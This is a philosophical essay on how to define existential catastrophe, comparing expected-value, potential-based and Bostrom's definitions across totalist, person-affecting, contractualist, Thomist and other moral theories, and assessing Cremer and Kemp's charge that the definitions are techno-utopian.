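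A LessWrong reader discussing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition noticed that an unlikely but extremely valuable future can dominate the expected value. Suppose that, on the first scale, expansion has a 1 per cent probability, the plateau 79 per cent and extinction 20 per cent. An event that rules out expansion and raises the plateau's probability to 80 per cent destroys about 93 per cent of the expected value, even though there was a 99 per cent chance that humanity would never have expanded anyway. The reader was not sure that such an event should be called a catastrophe. Someone replied that Bostrom had this kind of case in mind, because a small chance of settling the galaxy accounts for much of the future's expected value. That is a fair account of Bostrom's reasoning, but it can persuade only people who already accept something like the first scale.

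### Where extinction is not the worst outcome

The formula can include outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose a future of vast suffering is worth −1000 on the first scale. An event that moved the whole 50 per cent probability of expansion to that future would reduce expected value by 1000, about twice as much as painless extinction would. Saying that humanity had lost 200 per cent of its potential is less natural. Beard and Torres say that the move to expected value encouraged more attention to "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They say Bostrom's view would appear to treat as acceptable a technologically mature civilisation that contains enormous happiness but even more suffering. That seems unfair to Bostrom, since he would presumably count this as a flawed realization if the suffering destroyed most of the value. But an expected-value definition makes it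 easier to say how much worse than extinction such a future would be.

The formula is less neutral about extinction itself. Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity's future has an expected value of −10 and painless extinction has a value of 0. With α at 50 per cent, the right side of the inequality is −5. An event that makes no difference causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognises the general problem. Some person-affecting views may not count extinction as a great loss, some people give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and others think human extinction would benefit other animals overall. She says that the definitions identify very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad, and that people who reject this assumption would need a different benchmark. Someone who rejects it only because humans harm animals could,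 for instance, measure catastrophes against the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

The formula can accommodate many theories of what makes a future good, provided that humanity's survival is good on balance and the theory can assign numbers to futures. Greaves says that someone who rejects expected value as a way of dealing with uncertainty can still use the basic idea by substituting whichever measure of a future's prospects they prefer.

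### Causing a catastrophe and discovering one

A definition of existential catastrophe should distinguish a catastrophe from the discovery that one has happened. Greaves shows that the simplest reading of "E[V given C]" does not. She imagines a dictatorship that advanced artificial intelligence has made permanent, although only its leaders know this. Other people reasonably hope to overthrow it, and their estimate of the future's value would collapse if they found out that they could not. But intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, not when people learned that the regime was permanent.

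On the simplest reading, we condition on C, which means revising our probabilities as we would if we learned that C happens. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that the dictatorship is permanent. If they then discover compelling evidence that it is, conditioning on that discovery might raise the probability to 99 per cent, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

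Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, under which we consider what would follow if the event happened, holding fixed everything the event does not cause. Discovering compelling evidence that the dictatorship is permanent would not make it permanent, so the probability stays at 20 per cent, and in the other 80 per cent of cases we have to imagine that the evidence is misleading. On this approach, the discovery causes almost no loss of expected value, while the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe. She compares the choice to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which an act can be a sign of a good outcome without causing it.

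Readers had raised similar worries on LessWrong. One said that if we learned a comet was almost certain to hit the Earth, the drop in expected value would itself be a catastrophe. Another joked that we could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. A third suggested that, for Christians, an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had tried to prevent such results by using objective probabilities, which do not change just because people learn something, while leaving value "deliberately subjective". When asked where the objective probabilities come from, one author suggested imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

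Greaves also considers objective probabilities. The probabilities of fundamental physics would be useless here, because if physics is deterministic, whatever happens always had a probability of 1. But there may be objective chances at a higher level of description. We say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads whether or not physics is deterministic, and Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". It is hard to say which level of description matters, since the chances might differ between chemistry, psychology and social science. Greaves leans towards using the probabilities that a person's evidence supports.

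One drawback is that the formula gives a loss of zero for an event that everyone already knows happened. If everyone in 2023 knows that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, assuming the takeover adds nothing to their evidence. Greaves suggests that we can still say the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe if we use the probabilities from just before it happened. People who share all their values could still disagree about these questions, because they concern evidence and causation.

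### How large and how lasting a loss

Once people agree on a value function and on the probabilities, they can calculate how much expected value an event destroys, but they still have to choose the threshold α. If the plateau in the three-future example is worth a fifth as much as expansion, the event destroys about 71 per cent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if α is 90 per cent. Greaves thinks the vagueness of "a large fraction" is desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

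Ord gives no figure either, though Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that an existential catastrophe always destroys "the greater part of our potential" and that "very little remains". The first phrase would be true of a 60 per cent loss, but the second suggests a much larger one. Convergence Analysis proposes changing his definition to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and calling smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes". The guide adds that such changes may still be important. On the first scale in the table, an event that destroyed 49 per cent of the expected value would do as much damage as about 245 plateaus, but with α at 50 per cent it would not quite count as an existential catastrophe.

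With a threshold, it also matters how we divide history into events. Suppose that seven disasters each destroy 10 per cent of the expected value that remains. Together they destroy about 52 per cent, but none is an existential catastrophe on its own. We could treat the whole series as one event, or use Greaves's version of the definition based on objective chances, which compares expected value at the beginning and end of a period. This would suit slow catastrophes such as climate change. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord, who dates such a catastrophe to the moment when our actions make the disaster almost certain, which may be long before it happens.

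Greaves prefers a definition that also requires the loss to be permanent, partly to exclude the sadist who tortures an astronomical number of people this century and then dies. But in one sense the sadist does cause a permanent loss, since it will always be true that the future, as seen from the 2020s, lost most of its expected value. To exclude the sadist, we have to assess each later period separately. Life after 2200 is as good as it would have been anyway, so the loss is not permanent in this sense. By contrast, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow reduces the expected value of every later century. If we judge permanence by expectations at the time of the takeover, this loss counts as permanent even though the regime might later fall.

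The suffering of the sadist's victims could be as great a loss as human extinction under the definition's own value function. The size of the loss therefore cannot justify excluding the case, and Greaves has to rely on the point that no realistic threat resembles the sadist. But someone who thinks preventing torture matters most may not want a definition that excludes the case she would most want to prevent, however unlikely it is.

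An argument in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* would make permanence mostly unnecessary. It holds that lasting collapses and dictatorships are so bad because they trap humanity on Earth, where it will die out much sooner than it would have among the stars. Most of the loss therefore comes from early extinction, and only a little from worse lives in the meantime. This is true on the first scale, where a whole future on Earth is worth a thousandth of expansion. On the second, a good life on Earth has nine tenths of the value, so a dictatorship that made it miserable would destroy a great deal even if humanity would never have left.

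### Existential eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases the future's expected value, rather than destroying most of it, an "existential eucatastrophe". They take the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". The origin of life may be an example, since the Earth's future was probably worth much more in expectation afterwards. A successful escape from a totalitarian regime would be another. Greaves applies the idea to her example of the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow. On her account, if the revolt succeeds, an existential eucatastrophe has followed an existential catastrophe, and people were still right to fear the takeover.

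Whether a success counts as a eucatastrophe also depends on the value function. Greaves requires the increase in expected value to be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. In the three-future example, making expansion certain would nearly double expected value on the first scale, from 500.3 to 1000, but raise it by only about 30 per cent on the second, from 0.77 to 1. Settling space would therefore be a eucatastrophe on the first scale but only a considerable improvement on the second.

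The concept also helps to separate failures from catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that Bostrom compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than about things that never happen. If life could have arisen on some planet but did not, it would be odd to call the billions of lifeless years one long catastrophe. Greaves similarly says that one might count the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as a eucatastrophe without counting humanity's failure ever to build one as a catastrophe. On this view, some cases of permanent stagnation might not be catastrophes. If a society never reaches technological maturity, though nothing in particular prevented it, then arguably no event destroyed its prospects. An event that made settlement much less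 likely could still count as a catastrophe.

In practice, the same actions often reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. If humanity has a roughly even chance of an extremely good outcome, securing it would be a eucatastrophe and losing it would be a catastrophe, so anything that makes the outcome more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. If the outcome is already almost certain, securing it adds little, but losing it would still be a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord associate existential hope with making the world well prepared for whatever obstacles arise. Greaves finds this connection unclear, because if those obstacles are new dangers, preparing for them is another way to reduce existential risk.

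### Whether the definition is too abstract to use

One LessWrong reader accepted the expected-value definition as true but said that it "needs translation to gain any practical meaning", and preferred to speak of extinction or lost potential by default. Another complained that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made everything depend on the word "value". That complaint is accurate, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord openly say that much depends on the word. The preference for potential is harder to defend if Greaves is right that potential has to include both probabilities and values. "Potential" may be easier to understand in conversation, but people who use it still have to decide how much a plateau is worth.

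Cremer and Kemp object in more detail that Bostrom's definition, Ord's definition and the expected-value definition are all too ambiguous for a rigorous risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. They ask how severe the destruction has to be, how likely it is to be permanent, and how probable an event has to be before it counts as an existential risk. They also ask how to compare such a risk with the benefits of the action that creates it.

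Greaves's formula gives severity a precise meaning, so anyone who sets α at 50 per cent can say whether a given loss is large enough to count. It does not specify how certain we must be that a loss will last, or how probable a catastrophe must be before it deserves attention. The second omission seems reasonable, because even a very unlikely catastrophe carries some risk, and how much attention it deserves and how to weigh risks against benefits are separate questions from what counts as a catastrophe.

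Values are the harder part of the objection, because teams that agree on the evidence, the probabilities and α may still use different value scales. Cremer and Kemp add that abstract definitions can hide moral assumptions, sometimes even from the researchers who make them, whereas Bostrom's commitment to transhumanism is at least explicit. Teams can address this problem by publishing the value function with the estimate, so that readers can tell a disagreement about the plateau from one about the facts.

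## Whether the definition depends on totalism

Greaves's formula works with many value functions, but critics such as Cremer and Kemp suspect that the people who drew up the standard list of existential catastrophes had only one in mind. These critics argue that extinction and permanent stagnation seem comparably bad only to a totalist, who adds up the welfare of people not yet born. Someone who does not add it up has no obvious reason to list a fair society without advanced technology alongside extinction. She may even doubt that extinction would be a great loss if nobody suffered from it.

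One of Greaves's examples supports the charge. She thinks a definition ought to cover extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come sooner. Suppose the number falls from ten billion to a hundred million, and that after the transition people live exactly as well as before. On a totalist view, 99 per cent of the future welfare on Earth has been lost. Someone who cares about how well people live, but not about how many there are, will regret the deaths and hardship of the transition but find nothing wrong with the world that follows. Greaves says the cases researchers worry about are "generally" ones in which total welfare falls massively. She explains in a note that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could, at least in principle, count too.

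The charge matters because totalism has a consequence that most people find hard to believe. It implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a billion people with very good lives, because multiplying welfare per person by the number of people gives a higher total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of an interview, shows how it also follows from assumptions that look harmless. The argument starts with a billion people whose lives are worth 100 each. Adding another billion at 80 seems to make things better, since their lives are good and nobody else loses. Bringing everyone to 92 seems better again, since the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses. There are now twice as many people, each slightly worse off than the first billion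 were. If we repeat these steps often enough, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and we have to call it better than the world we started with.

### Where Bostrom adds up lives

Bostrom states this assumption openly in the 2013 paper, before he estimates how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. He considers "a simplified version of one important class of normative theories" rather than trying to settle disagreements about value. In this version, good lives add up regardless of when people live them, which his estimates of future lives require. He also supposes that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or will exist only if we act in a certain way.

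One can add up lives without accepting the rest of totalism. A doctor who would rather save five patients than one adds up lives, but she may see no comparable reason to have five children rather than one. People who may never exist get the same weight as people who are already here only if we assume that not existing yet makes no difference. Without that assumption, nearly all of the 10^16 future lives drop out of Bostrom's calculation.

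Neither assumption appears in the definition, where "desirable" leaves room for other values. But Bostrom also uses the calculation to support a rule he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents this as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. Even so, under this rule it matters a great deal which events count as existential catastrophes. If a policy made a permanent dictatorship one percentage point more likely and a permanent but fair plateau two points less likely, someone following maxipok would choose it. A totalist who expects astronomical numbers of future people might agree, because she thinks both outcomes lose nearly all of the future's potential value, but hardly anyone else would.

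### Bostrom's appeal to other moral outlooks

Bostrom argues, as part of his defence, that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one might prevent another that would have been worse. If a virus sterilised humanity a year before a regime of permanent torture would have taken over, the resulting extinction might be the better outcome. So someone who rejects totalism can use the term without contradicting herself, but this gives her no reason to want a term that groups these particular events together.

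Bostrom points to moral outlooks that do not judge outcomes by adding up welfare. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who would base the ethics of future generations on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thinks that the shape of human history matters beyond the quality of life at each moment, much as the shape of a person's life matters beyond her separate experiences. Bostrom infers that Adams would see a strong reason to avoid an existential catastrophe, because it would end the project or drastically curtail it.

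That inference is good for extinction but less good for a plateau. A society without new technology could go on becoming more just for centuries, and its members would still have grandchildren to hope for. Its physicists might run out of experiments they could build, so some of the search for knowledge would stop. But Adams gives no sign of thinking this would be nearly as bad as losing the whole project.

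Bostrom briefly lists several other reasons. An existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. He thinks most people would favour reducing the risk after informed deliberation, even if hypothetical future people had no say. We may have duties to our ancestors, who passed on an unfinished civilisation. Hear This Idea explains that earlier generations worked in the trust that later ones would benefit, and that allowing an existential catastrophe would betray that trust. Bostrom adds that if God made the world, He might be displeased if we destroyed it. Finally, if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

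Most of these reasons cover only part of what the definition covers. The comparison with genocide is about killing, so it does not apply to a population that stops having children. Preferences count against a plateau only if people want what further technology would bring. As for ancestors, a medieval farmer who cleared a field for her descendants would presumably not feel betrayed if they were still farming it happily in a million years. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk is a dominant priority on many theories that add up consequences, but only "a very important concern" on many others. He also mentions James Lenman, who argues that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon.

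### What else could be wrong with extinction

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches extinction as a contractualist. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. People can object only on behalf of individuals, and someone who never exists has no objection to make. Cremer and Kemp cite her view that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent millions or billions of births. If everyone freely decided to have no children and was content with the decision, it is hard to see whom they would wrong.

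Johann Frick also denies that the unborn have a complaint, but he thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives us a reason to keep it going. Similarly, someone who wants the Welsh language to survive has a reason to make sure each generation includes Welsh speakers, but not to have as many speakers as possible. On Frick's view, extinction is therefore a great loss, but a future with a trillion people need not be better than one with a billion. The view's other implications depend on what "humanity" means, and in a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers who write about extinction use the word in many ways. A few scattered bands of survivors would preserve humanity if the word means the biological species, but they might not if it also includes the culture that humans have built up.

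In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that never existing cannot harm merely possible people, who therefore have no claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that neither theory requires this assumption. If they are right, contractualists could count the claims of possible people. They still would not be totalists, because contractualists usually compare objections one at a time rather than adding them together, so a trillion claims to exist need not outweigh one serious complaint from a living person. Counting these claims would also create a new difficulty, since a couple who decided against a third child would apparently have to answer that possible child's claim to exist.

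Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that much of what we do has a point only because of "the afterlife", by which he means the lives other people lead after we die. As the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* describes it, he asks us to imagine that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after we have died of natural causes. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where everyone has become infertile. We die no earlier in either case, yet he predicts that knowing humanity will end would cause widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". For example, a researcher looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years would have little reason to continue. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures, draws out a contrast with personal immortality.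 Many people have given up hope of living forever but still value their activities much as before.

If this prediction is correct, contractualists have more grounds for objecting to extinction than it first seemed. An infertile population that knew its situation would suffer the sort of trauma that Finneron-Burns counts as a reason against extinction. Extinction would be painless only for people who did not know about it or did not mind.

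Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, gives four kinds of reasons for caring about future generations. We have an interest in having successors because our projects depend on them. We love humanity. We value many things, such as music or a craft, and valuing them involves wanting them to last. We also have a kind of reciprocity with later generations, because they depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for much of the point of what we do. Greaves, reviewing the book, explains that Scheffler rejects the broadly utilitarian account largely because it suggests that we care about future generations out of moral duty and sympathy.

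According to Scheffler, these attachments give us reason to want generations to continue indefinitely "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". His account therefore covers more than extinction. A permanent dictatorship would fail the condition, and permanent destitution presumably would too, but the fair society would meet it. Because he emphasises preserving what we already value, his account might even favour that society over a posthuman civilisation in which most of those things had disappeared. The account's weakness is that it relies on attachments people happen to have, so somebody who cares about nothing that will outlive her may have no such reasons.

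Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, develops much more fully the theological outlook that Bostrom mentions in a sentence, starting from the moral theory of Thomas Aquinas. For Aquinas, our natural inclinations show God's plan for us, and one of them is to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to procreate. If we drove ourselves extinct, we would collectively and irreversibly fail in that duty and in every other part of our natural end, because all of them require us to exist. Riedener also argues that a species that died from its own weapons or machines would be guilty of pride, which Aquinas considers the gravest sin, because it would have overestimated its power and, in effect, decided matters of life and death that belong to God. On this view, humans are also the only bodily creatures that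 can know God, so their disappearance would be a loss to creation.

Riedener mentions the million billion lives that extinction might prevent, but he uses the number to show how presumptuous we would have been to cause our own extinction, not to measure lost welfare. He believes that many Christians can accept the core of these arguments without Aquinas's views on sex or the death penalty, though he notes that the Cathars considered reproduction a moral evil. He also limits the argument to cases in which humans cause their own extinction and no other intelligence takes over, so it does not directly apply to an asteroid or a dictatorship.

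### Counting only people who exist anyway

Person-affecting views are the hardest to fit to the standard list. If humanity dies out because people stop having children, and those alive live out their lives in comfort, the outcome is worse for nobody. The same reasoning can excuse a permanent dictatorship. A takeover would change who meets whom, so after a few generations everyone alive would owe their existence to it. Suppose Ivan is born under the regime two hundred years later, and his life is hard but worth living. The regime is not worse for him, since he would never have lived without it. On a strict person-affecting view, ten thousand years of oppression might therefore be little worse than one lifetime of it. This is a version of Parfit's nonidentity problem, and it is one reason few people are satisfied with the strict view.

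Many philosophers add an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good in itself. On this view, a regime whose subjects would be better off never having lived is terrible, and becomes worse with every generation. But the asymmetry also seems to make extinction attractive, because any realistic future contains some miserable lives, which count against it, and its happy lives don't count in its favour. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, resists this kind of inference and argues that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

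Bostrom points out that person-affecting views can also attach great importance to technological maturity. With good enough technology, people might repair their bodies indefinitely or live as software, so those who already exist could lose a great deal if it never arrives. Suppose each person alive expects to live another forty years, with a 1 per cent chance that the technology will arrive in time to give her 100,000 years instead. Her expected remaining life is about 1,040 years, and a permanent plateau would remove about 1,000 of them, or 96 per cent. On these assumptions, the fair society is almost as bad for existing people as immediate death. Bostrom's 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence uses similar reasoning.

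The charge of totalism is therefore slightly inaccurate. Treating a fair plateau as comparable to extinction requires believing that a vastly greater quantity of life is vastly better, whether more people live or the same people live longer. It does not strictly require counting the unborn. Someone who doubts that 100,000 years of life are worth 2,500 times as much as forty can reject both arguments.

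### Four outcomes compared

The table applies these theories to four outcomes. In painless extinction, people stop having children and everyone lives out a comfortable life. In permanent subsistence, a small population survives, with lives that are hard but still worth living. The plateau is the fair and happy society that makes no major technological progress. Under the dictatorship, most people are miserable for as long as humanity lasts. "Yes" means the outcome is among the worst that could happen, according to the theory, or, for contractualism, among the worst things anyone could bring about. A dagger marks an entry inferred from the theory's principles.

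| Theory | Painless extinction | Permanent subsistence | Fair plateau | World dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if technology would bring vast numbers of good lives | Yes |
| Strict person-affecting view | No† | No, beyond the harm to people now alive† | Only if people now alive would otherwise live extremely long† | No, beyond the harm to people now alive† |
| Person-affecting view with the asymmetry | No† | No, beyond the harm to people now alive† | Only if people now alive would otherwise live extremely long† | Yes, if lives are worse than nothing† |
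| Contractualism | No, if nobody suffers† | Probably† | No† | Yes† |
| Humanity valuable for its own sake | Yes | Depends on what "humanity" means† | No† | Unclear† |
| Scheffler's attachments | Yes | Yes† | No† | Yes† |
| Thomist Christianity | Yes | No† | No† | Unclear† |
| Adams's shared project | Yes† | Yes† | Only in part† | Yes† |

Cremer and Kemp say there is a strong case for concern about extinction under different theories of value, but that there may be far more disagreement about other outcomes. This is right about the plateau, which only totalism and some versions of the person-affecting view rank among the worst outcomes, and then only under optimistic assumptions about technology. But it is wrong, or at least too sweeping, about dictatorship. The table shows about as much support for ranking dictatorship among the worst outcomes as for ranking painless extinction there, and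 dictatorship is bad under some theories that find little wrong with painless extinction. The agreement about extinction is probably due in good part to most people imagining a violent one, in which billions of people die early.

Cremer and Kemp also conflate two claims that need different evidence. Their fullest argument is that the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is weak. Duties to later generations or civilisational virtues give us reasons to prevent extinction, they argue, but do not show that the far future should dominate our decisions. That may well be true, but it does not affect which events count as existential catastrophes. Elsewhere they suggest that researchers could begin by specifying dystopias that are bad according to most theories of value, which only makes sense if there is some agreement about which outcomes other than extinction are bad.

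Cremer and Kemp warn that the usual methods for giving each theory some weight, instead of choosing between them, tend to let totalism dominate once large future populations are assumed. Suppose Leila is 99 per cent confident that only people now alive matter and gives totalism the remaining 1 per cent. Suppose also that extinction would mean the loss of eight billion lives on the first view and 10^16 on the second. If she weights each loss by her confidence in the view, totalism contributes more than ten thousand times as much to the total, so she would act much like a totalist despite almost entirely rejecting totalism. Bostrom thinks we clearly should take moral uncertainty into account but regards the right method as an open question.

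### Extinction as the benchmark

Greaves's benchmark works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad, and on several theories in the table a painless extinction would not be. Her formula uses the immediate and painless death of everyone as the benchmark. For someone who cares only about people now alive, that is a loss of 320 billion years of life if eight billion people would each have lived another forty good years. A pandemic that killed 60 per cent of people at random would mean a loss of 192 billion years. With the threshold at 50 per cent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity recovered completely within a century, whereas a totalist who expected 10^16 future lives would see a tiny fraction of the future lost. If the benchmark were extinction through childlessness instead, the loss to existing people could be close to zero, and a bad flu season might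 cause a greater loss.

The benchmark can also be too high. On Riedener's reading of Aquinas, extinction is a complete failure of humanity's purpose, and perhaps nothing that leaves people alive and able to know God is nearly as bad. A permanent dictatorship might then not count as an existential catastrophe, however miserable its subjects were.

Totalism is neither sufficient nor necessary for using the benchmark. A totalist may think other animals would gain more from human extinction than humans would lose, and Greaves cites Scheffler and Riedener for the idea that extinction might be enormously bad for reasons other than lost welfare. She leaves open what benchmark other people should use, but thinks they are likely to count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe anyway.

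An existential catastrophe could be defined as any event about as bad as a permanent world dictatorship. Totalists and most contractualists could accept this benchmark, but they would still disagree about whether painless extinction was bad enough to qualify. A totalist who expected astronomical numbers of future people would also count permanent stagnation in a fair society.

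## The charge that the definition is techno-utopian

Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who wrote the definitions of existential catastrophe do not hold roughly the same range of values as everyone else. If they are right, disagreements about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes matter more. They were criticising their own field: when they first published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom and Ord did, and Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. The 2024 text is a revised version that became a book chapter.

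### The argument

They make many complaints, but their main argument about the definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe rest on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.
2. Few people hold these views, and fewer still hold all three.
3. A field that speaks for the whole of humanity, and advises governments, should not rest on values that few people hold.
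4. So the study of existential risk should not rest on those definitions.

Total utilitarianism combines totalism with the claim that we ought to maximise total welfare. Cremer and Kemp do not argue that any of the three views is false. When they announced the paper on a forum for effective altruists, they said they agreed with some facets of each. They want the field to develop other approaches and rely less heavily on one.

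To support the first premise, Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as three beliefs. The first is that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, largely because posthuman lives would be better than ours. The second is that failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to do so, would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this, if necessary by exceptional means.

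The second belief is itself a definition of existential catastrophe, so anyone who adopts Bostrom's classes more or less accepts it, but they need not accept the other two. For example, a virologist who thinks that only people now alive matter is not a techno-utopian, but she might still use Bostrom's techno-utopian definition in a paper on pandemics because her readers know it.

Cremer and Kemp allow for people like Nadia by calling the techno-utopian approach an ideal type, a simplified picture that no single author need fit. They note that we can talk about capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. That is a reasonable way to describe a tradition, but it can't show what a particular definition means. Capitalist countries usually have stock exchanges, for example, but we can't infer that a particular small one does. In a note, they say that their criticisms apply to whichever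 elements of the approach a publication relies on. We therefore have to check the first premise text by text. It is largely true of Bostrom's four classes, which count any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe. It is much less clearly true of a definition that mentions only potential or expected value.

The approach has been influential. By May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. But Cremer and Kemp add that the rival frameworks offered no other definition of existential risk. Researchers who disliked Bostrom's definition therefore had little else to cite, so the citations are weak evidence that researchers agreed with him.

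The paper's reception is also a reason to be cautious about how much agreement there was. According to Cremer and Kemp, more than twenty people reviewed the drafts, and the published text was version 28. They say some reviewers told them that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it was not dominant if it existed, and then tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, replied that he was sorry to hear this and would be glad to fund criticism of the movement's ideas. Several funders said that they would not hold the paper against Cremer and Kemp. One forum reader thought the paper described the approach accurately but argued poorly, because it tried to cover too much and often made assertions backed by only a citation or two. None of this shows who is right about the definition, but if researchers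 expect to be penalised for questioning a common assumption, we cannot infer from their silence that they share it.

### Whether an unpopular view is a bad basis

Cremer and Kemp have only indirect survey evidence for the second premise, and they say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist claims if asked. Even if the premise is true, it concerns people's reasons, whereas a definition specifies which events count as existential catastrophes. A contractualist and a totalist can both count a permanent world dictatorship as one, for different reasons. So the definition could rest on rare values and still mostly match what other people fear. The main exception is the fair society that makes no technological progress.

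An obvious reply to the third premise is that an unpopular view may be true. Most Europeans in 1700 saw little wrong with slavery, and the few who objected were right. Cremer and Kemp accept that a view's popularity has no bearing on whether it is right. They argue that nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so relying exclusively on one is risky, particularly if most of the people affected would not choose it.

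They worry that a small elite might make this choice for everyone. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection would be unlikely to produce. By this definition, a committee of epidemiologists that approves vaccines is an elite, but few people mind, because it decides whether a vaccine works, which most of us cannot judge. We would mind if it also decided how much freedom we should give up to avoid an infection, because epidemiologists have no special authority on that question. Similarly, an expert on volcanoes may know better than the rest of us whether an eruption would end agriculture, but not whether a permanent end to agriculture is nearly as bad as extinction.

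Moral specialisation is a good defence of longtermists' dominance in their field as long as the field only produces research. People who care about animals run animal charities, and nobody expects those charities to employ a representative sample of meat eaters. Similarly, if longtermists care unusually strongly about the far future, perhaps every moral outlook does better by its own standards when longtermists dominate the small field that studies it and other people dominate everything else. The defence is weaker when researchers recommend policies that would bind everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers fitting every person with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that officials could monitor, in case some future invention made mass destruction easy. An animal charity that proposed something similar could not defend itself by saying that other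 people were free to run other charities.

Cremer and Kemp would put such policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens. The forum reader who criticised the paper objected that it does not discuss how to include future generations in a democratic process. People not yet born cannot vote, and a policy that suits every living voter might still be disastrous for them, so a vote among the living is not neutral either. But anyone who spoke for future people would need a view about what they would want. A longtermist might say that they would want humanity to settle space, while a citizen who admired the fair society might say that they would want good neighbours and clean rivers. Giving future people more weight would therefore not settle whether the definition should include stagnation.

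### Values hidden behind abstract words

Bostrom's classes mention technological maturity, so anyone who doesn't value it can see what to reject. Neither Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", nor the one based on "a large fraction of expected value" mentions technology. Cremer and Kemp think this more abstract wording may make the problem of techno-utopianism worse. They argue that it can mask values without removing them, and that readers find it easier to correct for values they can see.

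Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is how Ord applies his definition in *The Precipice*. The last chapter describes humanity's potential largely in terms of settling space and transforming ourselves. Ord also counts an unrecovered collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp take such a collapse to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, and they say Ord does not explain why farming, cities or writing would make us more likely to fulfil our potential. They say that someone who values virtue, freedom or equality may not find a future without industry abhorrent.

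A reader on the forum wrote that 48.6 per cent of infants and children would die in a future of permanent collapse, which is a reason to find it abhorrent that has nothing to do with space or posthumans. Another answered that such a future would be tolerable under some moral codes and not others, which was the paper's point. Few moral codes can be indifferent to the death of nearly half of all children. But the figure shows only that collapse would be terrible. Our ancestors lived with similar losses for most of history, and most of us don't conclude that humanity might as well not have existed. To rank permanent collapse with extinction, Ord needs a view about how much better the future would otherwise have been. His definition does not state that view, so readers have to look for it in his examples.

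Those examples are not part of the definition. A reader who thinks humanity's potential lies in justice and friendship can consistently accept Ord's wording and reject his account of collapse. She cannot do the same with Bostrom's four classes, because stagnation is one of them. Bostrom's general definition is more like Ord's in this respect. *Extinction of the human species* notes that it leaves "desirable" open to interpretation, and that the complaint about transhumanism concerns Bostrom's own descriptions of desirable futures.

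The masking objection is more about how people use abstract definitions than about what they mean. Suppose a government asks a panel for the probability of existential catastrophe this century, and the panel answers 8 per cent. An official who doesn't mind stagnation can ask how much of the 8 per cent is stagnation if the report uses Bostrom's classes, but she may not think to ask if it refers to "destruction of potential" instead.

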